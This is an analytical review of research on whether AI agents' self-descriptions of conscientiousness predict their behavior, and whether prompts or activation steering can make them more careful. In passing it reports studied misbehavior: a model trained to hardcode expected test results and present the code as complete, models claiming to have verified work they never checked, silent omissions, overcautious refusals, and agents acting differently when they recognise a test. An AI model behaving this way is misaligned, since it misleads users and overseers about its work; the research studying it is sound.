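The average conscientiousness scores of GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 have a standard deviation of about 0.35, compared with 0.73 among people. The ratio of the two, *u*, is about .48, though three models from one developer give only a rough estimate. At that ratio, a correlation of .30 among people would fall to .15 among models, and one of .20 would fall to .10. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of .12, which is consistent with models' self-ratings being about as informative as people's but varying half as much.

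Scores vary even less within a single model. GPT-5's score varied by only 0.16 from run to run, which would reduce a correlation of .20 to about .04. With 27 runs, a simple regression would then get the direction right about 59% of the time, compared with 84% if the correlation were still .20. In the study by Han and colleagues, the share of associations in the human direction ranged from 45% to 62% depending on the trait. Those figures are close to chance, but a weak, human-like link would produce much the same result.

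The questionnaire also can't distinguish between models that score at the top of the scale. Two models could both score 5.00 even if one tests its code twice as often as the other, and repeating the questionnaire wouldn't reveal the difference.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, show how uniform self-ratings can be. They tested 25 models on traits that include impulsiveness, roughly the opposite of deliberation. They first rewrote questionnaire statements to describe the advice a model gives. For example, a statement about thinking before acting became one about recommending that people think before they act. They then turned the statements into about 2,300 scenarios in which a user asks for advice on choosing between two options, and asked ten people which option was better in each.

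In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a discounted trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people asked preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking at once. Taubenfeld and colleagues left such clear cases out of the comparison with self-ratings and used only scenarios in which fewer than 70% of people agreed. When one option is obviously better, even a model that usually favors caution could have good reason to advise against caution.

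All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive option in more than half of the scenarios.

This doesn't show that the models described themselves wrongly, because the midpoint of a rating scale need not correspond to a 50% rate of impulsive advice. A model could sincerely favor thinking things through and still choose the quicker option in most cases where people are split, particularly since the researchers told it to commit to one option. It is more informative to compare how the models rank on the two measures. Taubenfeld and colleagues report that models' self-ratings often failed to predict which of them gave more impulsive advice. However, every model rated itself in the lower half of the scale, which limited how well the ratings could distinguish between them.

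*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) likewise found substantial gaps between self-reports and decisions in 14 models, after pairing each questionnaire facet with its own behavioral test and using human data to make the scores more comparable. Such a gap shows that a model's rating is too high or too low, but not whether models with higher ratings also behave more carefully. If every model's rating were too high by the same amount, the ratings would still rank the models correctly.

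A narrow range of scores is a partial defense of the questionnaires as evidence about whether models know anything about their own habits, but not as a way to choose an agent. A buyer has to choose among existing models, and if they all give themselves about the same score, for whatever reason, the score can't help the buyer choose.

The narrow range also explains the result of Contreras's study less well than it explains some others. The models' self-rated guardedness differed enough to give a reliability of .94, but its correlation with observed caution was still slightly negative.

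### Asking about specific habits

"Does a thorough job" is a vague description of an agent. A model's self-reports might predict its behavior better if the questions named particular behaviors and offered the same answer options that observers use to describe them.

Song and colleagues compared models' self-reports with their behavior on the 23 axes of AGENTHABIT. For each axis, they asked a model a multiple-choice question about how it typically behaves, such as what it does when it can't meet all of a user's requirements. They asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. They then checked whether the model's most frequent answer matched its most common behavior in the 86 everyday tasks.

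On average, the 14 models in this comparison were right on 50.9% of the axes, or about 12 of 23. Random guessing would give 33.3%. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, with 16 axes right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, with 8, about what guessing would give. The most capable model in a family wasn't always the most accurate. Claude Opus 5 got fewer right than Claude Sonnet 5, and Qwen 3.7 Max got fewer right than the smaller Flash.

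This is the best result for self-reports in any of these studies, and the format probably helped. The questions used the same categories as the observations, and each answer was about one concrete habit. Shuffling the options also kept a preference for the first or last one from being mistaken for self-knowledge.

But random guessing is too weak a baseline, because a model that knows how chatbots usually behave could beat it without knowing anything about itself. In the same tasks, agents presented their first result without a visible check more than half the time. A model that chose "no visible check" because chatbots rarely check would be right about most models, probably including itself. The profiles of different models were also quite similar, so a generic description of an assistant would fit many of them.

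A better test would compare each model's answers with its own profile and with the profiles of the other 13. If GPT-5.6 Terra's answers described Claude Opus 5 as well as they described GPT-5.6 Terra, they would summarize modern assistants well but wouldn't help a user choose one. Song and colleagues have the data for this comparison, but their published figure is an average across models and doesn't include it.

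The 50.9% also covers all 23 axes, from web searching to decorative symbols, so accuracy could be good on habits with little moral weight and poor on checking or keeping to requirements, where the flattering answer is obvious. Contreras's contrast between verbosity and guardedness suggests this is a real possibility.

Even asking a model about a specific act may not reveal what it will do. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model often judged an act harmful when asked about it separately, but still carried it out during a test.

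## When do a model's statements about itself match what it does?

A questionnaire score may fail to predict behavior because the questions are too broad. Asking a colleague whether she intends to proofread tomorrow's newsletter tells you much more about whether she will do it than knowing that she is conscientious. In people, broad traits seldom correlate above .20 with a specific behavior, while Kocielnik and colleagues cite an average of about .47 for intentions. The negative results for Big Five questionnaires, including those of Han and colleagues, might therefore mean only that researchers asked models the wrong questions.

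A model's statements about itself match its behavior better when the questions are more specific, but mostly while its answers are still in the conversation where it does the task. Models can often describe a habit that researchers have recently trained into them. Neither result shows that a model can describe how carefully it works by default.

### Asking about an intention

The Theory of Planned Behavior, which Icek Ajzen set out in 1991, treats intention as the best predictor of an act. Intention depends on the person's attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel to do it, and how much control they think they have over doing it. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Designing Theory-based Mobile Health Interventions* (2017) notes that attitude had the strongest association with intention in research on diet and drinking, and that the theory covers only behavior people can control.

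A question based on the theory specifies an action, its target, the context and the time. The first two examples below come from the questionnaires that Kocielnik and colleagues used, and the third is a made-up equivalent for a coding agent.

| | BFI statement | Intention statement | Coding equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Does a thorough job" | "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" | I intend to run every test on this payment module before reporting that I'm done |
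| Action and target | Any work | Turning over cards cautiously | Running the module's tests |
| Context | Not stated | One card game | This repair job |
| Time | Not stated | The next 20 rounds | Before the final report |

Asking an agent whether it intends to test a payment module doesn't show whether it will remember to call a customer back. Even if answers to such specific questions always predicted what the agent did, they would measure many separate intentions, and researchers would still have to show that those intentions form one trait.

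### Specific and broad questions compared

Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the same four kinds of task that Han and colleagues had used. The tasks cover honesty, sycophancy, implicit bias and risk taking in a card game. For each task, the researchers wrote questions about two strategies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. A model answered questions about one strategy but was never told to follow it, and the researchers then scored how well its behavior fit that strategy.

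Each model did this under 27 combinations of settings for each strategy. The questions and the task shared a conversation in one version and were in separate conversations in the other. The researchers also ran the experiment with the BFI-44. The correlations below were calculated within each model, then averaged across models.

| Task | Specific questions, shared conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations | Best Big Five trait, shared conversation |
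|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (confidence ratings) | .67 | .53 | .07 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to the user) | .47 | −.07 | .06 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .06 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | −.03 |

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behavior at an average of .40 outside the implicit bias task, which is within the range for human intentions. Only three of the 88 Big Five correlations were statistically significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance. Conscientiousness, which the researchers paired only with the honesty task, correlated .05 with behavior.

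As Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison favors the specific questions because they name the strategy on which the model is then scored. In every task except the card game, the results form two clusters, one for each strategy. The correlations in those tasks mostly show whether a model's behavior matches the strategy it endorses more strongly, rather than whether a slightly firmer intention goes with slightly different behavior.

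This also suggests a simple explanation for the negative correlations on implicit bias. The models sorted words in much the same stereotyped way whichever strategy the questions named. If they also endorsed unbiased sorting more strongly, their stated intentions would be strongest where their behavior matched them least. The researchers instead compare the models to people who try to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it.

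Big Five scores had almost no chance of predicting behavior in this design, because the small changes in a model's conscientiousness score were noise. When a model answered the questionnaire again under the same settings in a new conversation, its two sets of conscientiousness scores correlated only .03.

The study has only 11 data points for comparing models, one per model. Models that rated themselves as more conscientious on average did somewhat better on the honesty task (a standardized coefficient of .68), but the 95% interval runs from −.26 to 1.63, which includes zero. Two of the eight pairings of a trait with a task gave a significant result between models, one in the expected direction and one in the opposite. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports could help people choose between models, but these results are too little evidence to rely on.

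The objection to broad questionnaires is therefore partly right, since some of the null results do reflect a poor test. But the separate conversations show that asking specific questions didn't make models' self-descriptions match their behavior in general.

### How an earlier answer changes later behavior

A questionnaire that stays in the conversation is part of the text the model responds to, so it can change what the model does next, an effect called context priming. The averages across models show how large it can be:

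| Questions earlier in the conversation | Gave in to the user | Cards turned over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 8.9 |
| Big Five | 17% | 13.2 |
| Judging independently, or avoiding losses | 0% | 8.1 |
| Deferring when uncertain, or seeking gains | 43% | 18.9 |

Suppose a model has just given the highest rating to "I intend to follow independent judgement consistently". The conversation now describes someone who doesn't give in, so the most natural way to continue it is to hold firm. The questionnaire has acted as a weak instruction, and the model's behavior matches its statement partly because it was asked the question.

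Kocielnik and colleagues' design can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the model's answers, because both stay in the conversation. Changing the model's recorded ratings before the task begins could separate them. If its behavior followed the altered ratings, the effect would come from the answers rather than the questions.

Even answering the Big Five questionnaire first, which mentions neither dilemmas nor card games, cut the rate of giving in by more than two-thirds. An auditor who gave a model any of these questionnaires and then tested it for sycophancy in the same conversation would underestimate how often it gives in.

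Models' statements about sycophancy stayed fairly similar when the questions were moved elsewhere (the two versions correlated at .59), but their behavior in one version did not predict their behavior in the other (−.02). The statements stopped matching the behavior because the behavior had changed.

Statements about honesty matched behavior better, though not in most models. In separate conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of .86 to .97, while seven of the other eight models were at .15 or below. The average was .53, but the averaging method gives extra weight to very high correlations, and a plain average would be about .34. Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 (.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (.66) kept a positive overall correlation. Qwen 235B fell from .72 to −.14. Giving models characters to play made their statements more consistent but didn't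 make any other model's behavior match its statements.

### Habits that a model was trained to have

In some experiments, models have described themselves much more accurately. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to make risky choices. The examples showed the choices without describing them. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models said they were risk-seeking when asked how they tended to choose between two lotteries. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code also said that their code was insecure.

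*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) reports that models fine-tuned to give particular weights to different attributes when making decisions could state those weights accurately, and that further training made these reports more accurate. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) finds that a misaligned model's self-descriptions can change again when researchers train the model back toward good behavior.

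*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports that fine-tuning leaves simple traces in a model's internal activations, and that narrow fine-tuning can act like adding one constant direction to them. That direction is present both when the model chooses a lottery and when it answers a question about how it chooses, which is probably why its answers match its choices. The effect is weaker if the habit appears only after a particular trigger.

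A default habit, such as usually skipping the last check on a long task, comes from all of a model's training and shows up only as a rate over many tasks. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) suggest in *Strangers to Themselves* that no single pass through the model contains this rate, so the model may have no record of the habit to draw on when asked about it.

Changing a model's behavior by altering its internals also doesn't always change how it describes itself. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same steering directions to four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters while they answered questionnaires and while they played two gambling games. Directions built from descriptions of personality or risk-taking changed self-reports in 31 of 40 tests and behavior in none. Directions built from the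 model's own choices changed behavior in all 16 tests but barely affected self-reports. These results may not extend beyond small models answering general questionnaires. Betley and colleagues' question about lotteries was much closer to the trained behavior, which may be why the answers reflected it.

How often a model reports a habit can also depend on when it learned the habit. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe habits it has learned. They tested it on two hidden habits, one of which was to hardcode the expected test results for impossible coding problems and present the code as a complete solution. When they trained a habit into the model after building the add-on, the model reported it in 22% or 26% of answers, depending on the habit. When the habit had been there from the start, the rates were 8% and 10%. Without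 the add-on, direct questioning never revealed either habit. Researchers had deliberately trained in even the older habits, so ordinary defaults may be even harder for a model to report.

### What models know about their defaults

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could predict properties of their own replies to specific prompts, such as whether the reply would be an even number or favor a short-term option. Before being trained to do this, models did about as well as always guessing the most common reply. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. After training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o had trained on the same records of Llama's behavior.

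Binder and colleagues take a model's advantage in predicting its own behavior as evidence of introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) replies that this advantage could have other causes, such as differences in the models' training data. The method also failed for long replies, such as stories, and careful work on a forty-step task is closer to a story than to a short answer, such as an even number.

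Blandfort and Pawar tested default habits more directly by asking nine models (three of them both with and without reasoning) to predict how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer, lie under pressure or break a policy. Each of the nine tests covered many situations, and the correlations measure how well the models predicted which situations would produce more of the behavior.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
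|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description | .04 |
| The model on capable AI agents in general, given a description | .16 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | .24 |
| The model on capable AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | .28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the exact questions | .35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | .53 |

Models' statements about themselves matched their behavior better when the models were shown the exact questions. Asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not clearly better than smaller models at describing their own habits. The models seem to describe how AI assistants behave reasonably well, but to have little information about how they differ from one another. This may also explain much of the models' success in describing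 their work habits to Song and colleagues.

Naming the model did make the answers more flattering. Models given only a description predicted rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject.

Concrete wording isn't enough to make a model's self-ratings match its behavior. In Contreras's data on 25 models, self-rated verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words a model wrote, even though verbosity is a very concrete habit.

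### Which questions are worth asking

Asking an agent about its recent fine-tuning is more promising than asking "Are you a careful worker?" or "Would you hide a failed test?" Neither of those questions is worth asking, and the second has an obvious flattering answer. A company that has trained an agent on the company's support records could ask the agent how it now decides on refunds, and treat the answer as a hypothesis to check.

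Asking a model to compare situations can also help. When Blandfort and Pawar had models choose which of two situations would produce more of a behavior, the models' answers correlated with their behavior at .22, compared with .04 for direct estimates. A team could ask an agent whether it is more likely to skip the tests after a one-line fix or after a large change, then concentrate its own checks on the case the agent picks.

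The question should describe the situation and offer options that an observer could recognize in a trajectory. An example is "You have fixed a bug in a payment module that has a test suite. What will you most likely do before reporting the job as finished?" The options might be to run every test, run only the related ones, reread the change, or report at once.

It helps to ask a model about its behavior in more than one wording. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives two questions about ambiguous messages, one on the model's "default behavior" and the other on what it is "most likely to do", both with the same four options. If the answers differ, neither is much use. It also helps to ask the same question about capable AI agents in general. If that answer is the same, the model has probably described assistants in general rather than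 itself.

All of this belongs in a separate conversation from the task. The agent should have the same instructions and tools in both, but no questions or answers should carry over, including through a memory file or a summary that the harness saves.

The last step is to compare the agent's answer with a modest number of real runs. Suppose an agent predicts that it will run every test 95% of the time, but does so in only 18 of 30 runs. The observed rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 78%, so the prediction was clearly too high. If the team has time for only 30 runs, the agent's answers can help the team choose which situation to test.

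## Can an agent be made more conscientious?

Instructions can change specific habits in an agent, and researchers can shift a model's choices toward order or disorder by altering its internal activations. No one has yet shown that raising conscientiousness makes an agent more careful in general.

These experiments also help show whether conscientiousness is one trait. If researchers change one thing inside a model and the model then plans more, runs more tests and reports more of its failures, those behaviors probably share a cause.

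Even if a prompt that says "be conscientious" works, it is weak evidence that conscientiousness is a single trait. The model has learned which habits the word covers and can treat it as a list of separate instructions, one for each habit. It would be stronger evidence if a change aimed only at making an agent run tests also made its reports more truthful.

In each experiment, it therefore matters whether the agent's behavior changed and not just its description of itself, whether careful behavior that the experiment didn't target changed too, and whether anything got worse.

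### Telling a model to be conscientious

Han and colleagues used keywords describing people with strong self-regulation to write a persona prompt, which instructs a model to take on a character. They gave this prompt to their 12 models in three formats and repeated the questionnaires and the card game. They then tested whether they could tell from a model's scores if its prompt contained the persona.

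Self-rated conscientiousness clearly revealed the persona, with coefficients of 4.2 to 4.8, higher than those for self-rated self-regulation (2.2 to 2.9). The number of cards turned over did not reveal it, with coefficients of −0.14 to 0.20, none of them significant. The persona changed the models' risk taking by at most about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Agreeableness and openness had negative coefficients, but the regression included all the traits at once, so these two scores may have risen less than conscientiousness rather than fallen. The card game is a poor test of care, so the persona might have a larger effect on ordinary work.

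Personas can change the order in which an agent does its tasks. In *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents*, Newsham and Prince (2025) generated 500 daily schedules that mixed work, such as answering email, with personal activities, such as exercise. The agent had to complete every activity, and at each step it saw what it had finished and what remained, then chose what to do next. With a conscientious persona, GPT-4o moved work earlier and put off calls, exercise and time for reflection. With the opposite persona, it put off work. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly responded to either persona.

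Whether the conscientious version was a better worker is less clear, because it departed from the schedule far more than GPT-4o did without a persona. Both measures below run from 0 to 1:

| GPT-4o's persona | Opening stretch that matched the schedule | Changes needed to restore the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| None | .53 | .25 |
| High conscientiousness | .18 | .60 |
| Low conscientiousness | .00 | .89 |

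All ten personas in the study reduced the match. The agent wasn't told to keep to the order, so it wasn't disobeying. Still, an assistant that clears the inbox by postponing a scheduled call isn't obviously more dependable. Newsham and Prince wanted decoys that mislead hackers by imitating office workers, so they measured whether the behavior was plausible rather than good.

Software tasks have clearer standards. In *Agents with Feelings?*, Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed (2026) gave personas to teams of agents that wrote or reviewed code. In the coding teams, one agent planned, another wrote the program, and a third accepted it or sent it back, up to three times. Across four models and 659 tasks, both highly conscientious teams and fearful teams revised more, made more unnecessary revisions and used more text, without a consistent gain in performance.

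Those personas left out much of what makes someone conscientious. Ding and colleagues included work styles such as attention to detail and cautiousness, but excluded dependability, integrity and perseverance because their opposites would describe an agent as unreliable, unethical or unwilling to persist. Their result is therefore more informative about carefulness than about responsibility.

A persona seemed to help models judge whether documents were relevant. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), a highly conscientious persona made GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 more accurate on all three datasets, while the small Llama-3-8B gained little or got worse. But DeepSeek-V3 also did unexpectedly well with a persona low in conscientiousness, so part of its gain may have come from having any persona.

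### Asking for one behavior

An instruction can also specify a single behavior. Song and colleagues tested this on the 31-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's open model Gemma 4. For each of AGENTHABIT's 23 behavioral axes, they found the model's rarest behavior, added an instruction to adopt it, and ran the 86 everyday tasks again.

On average, the requested behavior rose from 3.6% to 23.0% in the larger model and from 3.3% to 21.5% in the smaller one. A few very large changes account for much of the average rise. The median rise was only 5.8 percentage points in the larger model and 8.1 in the smaller one.

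| Requested behavior | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss a loosely related topic instead of doing the task | 1.9% → 100.0% | 4.4% → 98.8% |
| Question the user both before and after the first answer | 6.3% → 52.7% | 6.1% → 61.6% |
| Claim to have checked the result, without showing how | 2.2% → 46.5% | 1.3% → 8.9% |
| Leave out whatever depends on a missing detail, without saying so | 1.6% → 11.6% | 1.6% → 1.6% |
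| Plan in stages and let the plan govern the work | 3.7% → 8.1% | 3.6% → 31.0% |
| Cite a source for each important claim | 4.1% → 6.6% | 3.2% → 8.5% |
| Run code mainly to verify a result | 0.4% → 1.2% | 0.6% → 1.9% |

Many of these behaviors are careless, because a model's rarest behavior is often one its developers trained it to avoid. The larger model's 10-point change in handling missing information means that it more often dropped part of the answer without telling the user. The smaller model did not change, which was, if anything, good for the user.

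The instructions about checking are the most relevant to conscientiousness. The larger model readily claimed to have checked its work when told to, but almost never followed the instruction to verify a result with code. Verification takes several extra steps, whereas the claim takes only a sentence. Gemma models also often finish these tasks without running any code, so the instruction had to overcome that tendency. A team that adds "verify your work" to a prompt should look for the checks in the trajectory, not in the final message.

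Each instruction mainly affected its own axis. In the larger model, about 29% of the labels on the targeted axis would have to change to restore the original pattern, compared with 10% on the other axes. The instruction to go off topic disrupted nearly every axis, and excluding it lowers the 10% to about 8%. Some of these side effects are due to chance, since the researchers ran each task only once per instruction. The published averages don't give the direction of the side effects, so they can't show whether an agent that planned more also checked more.

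Even a sensible instruction can have a cost, as with the prompt in *AgentAbstain* that made Claude Opus 4.7 overcautious.

Song and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the 12-billion-parameter Gemma on the work of Claude Opus 5, the model whose habits differed most from Gemma's. They trained one version to imitate 258 of Opus's trajectories and another to prefer Opus's trajectories to Gemma's own. On a scale where 1 would mean identical habits, Gemma's similarity to Opus on new tasks was .604 before training, .601 for the first version and .607 for the second. Neither change was significant.

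The training was light, with only 27 and 75 updates to a small add-on, so longer training might have worked. What the training rewards may also matter. Trinh and colleagues rewarded better questions, and the effect carried over to a second domain, though this doesn't show that any other careful behavior improved.

### How activation steering works

Activation steering changes a model without telling it anything. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The usual procedure is:

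1. Write pairs of texts about the same situation, such as one in which someone sorts the groceries and one in which they leave them in the bags.
2. Run the model on both sets of texts and record the activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the average for the disorganized texts from the average for the organized ones. The result is a direction.
4. Scale the direction to a length of 1 and call it *v*.
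5. While the model works on something new, replace each activation *h* at that layer with *h* + *cv*. A positive *c* pushes toward organization and a negative *c* pushes away from it.

If activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for organized texts and (1, 1) for disorganized ones, *v* would be (1, 0). Steering with *c* = 3 would then turn an activation of (2, 5) into (5, 5).

Too strong a push makes a model repeat itself or write nonsense, so researchers have to count unusable answers. They also need to try equally strong pushes in random directions, because any large disturbance might change some choices.

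### Steering conscientiousness

In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) refined this method by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at once. In a model with 8 billion parameters, they found a feature that was active in 347 of 500 descriptions of conscientious reactions and 31 of 500 descriptions of the opposite. These numbers barely changed when they reworded the descriptions, so the feature doesn't seem to depend on particular words.

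They then had the model advise users in situations from the TRAIT test set, and counted how often it recommended the more conscientious option:

| Method | Aimed at raising the trait | Aimed at lowering the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Steering the feature | 90.4% | 82.9% |
| Persona prompt | 86.1% | 82.2% |
| Steering with an average difference, as in the steps above | 71.5% | 76.3% |

Without any intervention, the rate was 87.0%. Steering the feature was the only intervention that shifted the advice as intended in both directions, and it left the share of usable answers about the same. The effect was modest, although the rate could have risen by at most 13 points.

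The same intervention also changed results on a test of social abilities, none of which the researchers had targeted. These are the percentages of correct answers for some of the published abilities:

| Ability | Trait lowered | No steering | Trait raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical competence | 44% | 46% | 62% |
| Responsibility management | 45% | 57% | 62% |
| Teamwork | 43% | 61% | 63% |
| Stress regulation | 47% | 61% | 62% |
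| Information processing | 47% | 47% | 51% |

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the pattern that conscientiousness produces in people. The gains from raising the trait are less certain than they appear, because few questions tested each ability. For responsibility management, the unrounded figures are consistent with 32 correct answers out of 56 without steering and 34 out of 55 with it. Only the gain in ethical competence is large. Lowering the trait had a larger effect, reducing teamwork scores by 18 points and stress regulation scores by 14.

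None of the abilities listed for conscientiousness got worse when the trait was higher. But the list is partial and omits creativity and adaptability, which too much order might harm. In the same study, raising other traits did make some abilities worse. Raising agreeableness, for example, lowered attention to detail from 50% to 37%. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports similar gains from steering conscientiousness, but it used the same feature, so it isn't independent confirmation.

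Liu and colleagues produced much larger changes. Across seven open models and their 20 patterns of behavior, steering toward one end of a pattern raised the share of choices at that end from 21.3% to 82.7%. Steering away lowered it to 9.6%, and almost every answer remained usable. The steering directions came from scenarios in which a model chose for itself, but they also worked when it gave advice or carried out a task.

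Models were much easier to make less organized than more organized, a difference these averages don't show. When Llama-3.1-8B chose for itself, steering it toward organization raised its share of organized choices from 75% to 85%, while steering it away cut the share to 2.5%. The study by Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern, which is partly explained by the models starting near the top of the scale.

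*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) reports that models steered toward high conscientiousness beat those steered toward low conscientiousness in 87.5% of comparisons on standard benchmarks. If this is mainly because steering toward low conscientiousness hurts performance, an agent with no steering might do just as well as one steered toward high conscientiousness.

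### The same choice for a different reason

Liu and colleagues compared directions taken from written reasons for a choice with directions taken from final answers. Both kinds could make Llama-3.1-8B leave six bags of groceries unpacked, but the model's explanations differed. When the direction came from reasons, the explanation was that it liked being spontaneous and flexible, whereas with the direction from answers, it was that it wasn't in the mood and that searching through the bags later was no big deal.

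The researchers call this trait drift, because the model makes the intended choice from an unintended motive. It happened for other patterns too. A direction meant to reduce perseverance made the model stop work on a set of shelves because other people could "deal with the imperfections", rather than because the work was tedious. The two kinds of direction had an average cosine similarity of .37 across the 20 patterns, so they were far from interchangeable.

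The direction taken from reasons is clearly better for a company that wants a more flexible assistant. The drift, in which a push toward disorder also produces low effort, is relevant to whether there is a common trait. We would expect it if the model linked organization with productiveness. It could equally come from how the sample answers were written, since a short answer that declines to tidy up easily sounds lazy.

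### Does one push change many careful acts?

The directions for organization and productiveness were almost unrelated in Llama-3.1-8B, which seems to count against a common cause, but unrelated directions can still affect the same choices. When Liu and colleagues applied a direction to a pattern it wasn't built for, it shifted choices by about 36 percentage points even if the two patterns' directions were unrelated. The direction built for the pattern shifted choices by 78 points, and a random direction of the same size shifted them by 9.

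This spillover isn't specific to conscientiousness. When steered toward one end of sensation seeking, the model left its recipes scattered, and its stated reason was that searching for them was exciting. A test that counted only choices would score the model as less organized. Some of the spillover may also come from a preference for option A, because the more controlled option was always B. Steering that changes several careful choices at once therefore doesn't show that they share a trait, unless the model's reasons and a set of unrelated choices are also checked.

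Tests of agents with tools point to a different common factor. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a Qwen model on five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. The model worked through 50 short scenarios under 36 conditions. Steering for autonomy cut its questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised its other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10.

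All five directions mainly changed how readily the model acted instead of asking. Even the deference direction made it ask less and act more. Yap didn't measure whether a question was needed, so the results don't show whether the model's judgment about when to ask changed.

Steering for persistence and risk calibration, the two traits closest to conscientiousness, made the model do less without making it do anything better. The risk calibration result is more surprising, because a simple classifier could predict that trait from the activations about as well as it could predict eagerness to use tools. A model can therefore contain information about a trait in a form that doesn't control its behavior. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) describes a similar result in earlier work on the Big Five, where directions detected traits well but steered them weakly.

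A better test of whether careful behaviors have a common cause would be to train one of them and measure whether the others change. Researchers could train an agent only to run tests before it reports a coding job as finished. They would then give it other kinds of work and measure how often it skipped files, hid failures, changed things it shouldn't have, or guessed when an instruction was ambiguous. To see how much any training changes these habits, they would train a second agent for as long on something irrelevant, such as writing shorter replies. They would also have to count completed tasks, because an agent that attempts less makes fewer mistakes.

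## How can carefulness be told apart from capability and style?

An agent can get a high carefulness score because it is skilled, has a large reasoning budget, works in a harness that forces checks, habitually announces plans, has learned to refuse readily, or recognizes it is being tested. Researchers can separate these factors from a careful disposition by varying them one at a time, but no one seems to have done this for all six in the same set of models.

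| Other explanation | How to test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Tell each model outright to do the careful act | Models that skipped the act also fail when told to do it |
| Reasoning budget | Run each model at several effort settings | Differences between models disappear at equal budgets |
| Harness | Run every model in every harness | Models change rank when the harness changes |
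| Announcing plans | Score only the tool calls and their results | High scores disappear without the prose |
| Refusal training | Pair each risky task with a similar one that the user has clearly authorized | The agent holds back on both |
| Test recognition | Run the same task with and without signs of a test | The agent is more or less careful when the signs are present |

### Skill

Zhao and colleagues correlated models' scores on the planful and deliberate factors, which they derived from recorded runs, with task success and release date:

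| Factor | Task success | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | .38 | .42 |
| Deliberate | .06 | −.24 |

Newer and more successful models announce plans more often. Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness directly aids success, but a correlation can't show that. Newer models are generally more skilled, and developers increasingly train them for agent work, which could raise both planfulness and success.

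The correlation between success and release date isn't published. If it were .50, the correlation between planfulness and success among models of the same age would be

(.38 − .42 × .50) / √((1 − .42²)(1 − .50²)) = .22.

The success figures are also raw averages, so a model that mostly ran easy benchmarks looks more skilled than it is.

Still, planfulness is not just skill, since a correlation of .38 leaves about 86% of the variance unexplained. Deliberation is even less related to skill, but that doesn't make it a good measure of care, because a model could score high by writing long analyses that change nothing.

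Skill matters more when researchers count mistakes. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested four open models as customer service agents in a simulated bank, with 3,120 runs. Many of the errors involved a rule that lets customers withdraw from a loan within 14 days of signing. The customer gave a calendar date, and the agents often miscounted the days. Having a second copy of the model review each action didn't help, probably because it made the same mistake. The agents never broke the rule about verifying a customer's identity, which requires no arithmetic.

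An agent that miscounts the days and approves a late withdrawal has broken a rule, but it hasn't necessarily been careless. A researcher could ask the model separately how many days have passed since the loan was signed, and leave out the cases it gets wrong.

### Reasoning budget

Many models now have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at different settings on the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 6.6 verification steps at its lowest setting and 12.3 at its highest on command-line tasks that it passed at both. On tasks it failed at both, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. A researcher who compared one model at high effort with another at low effort could easily mistake the effect of the setting for a difference in character.

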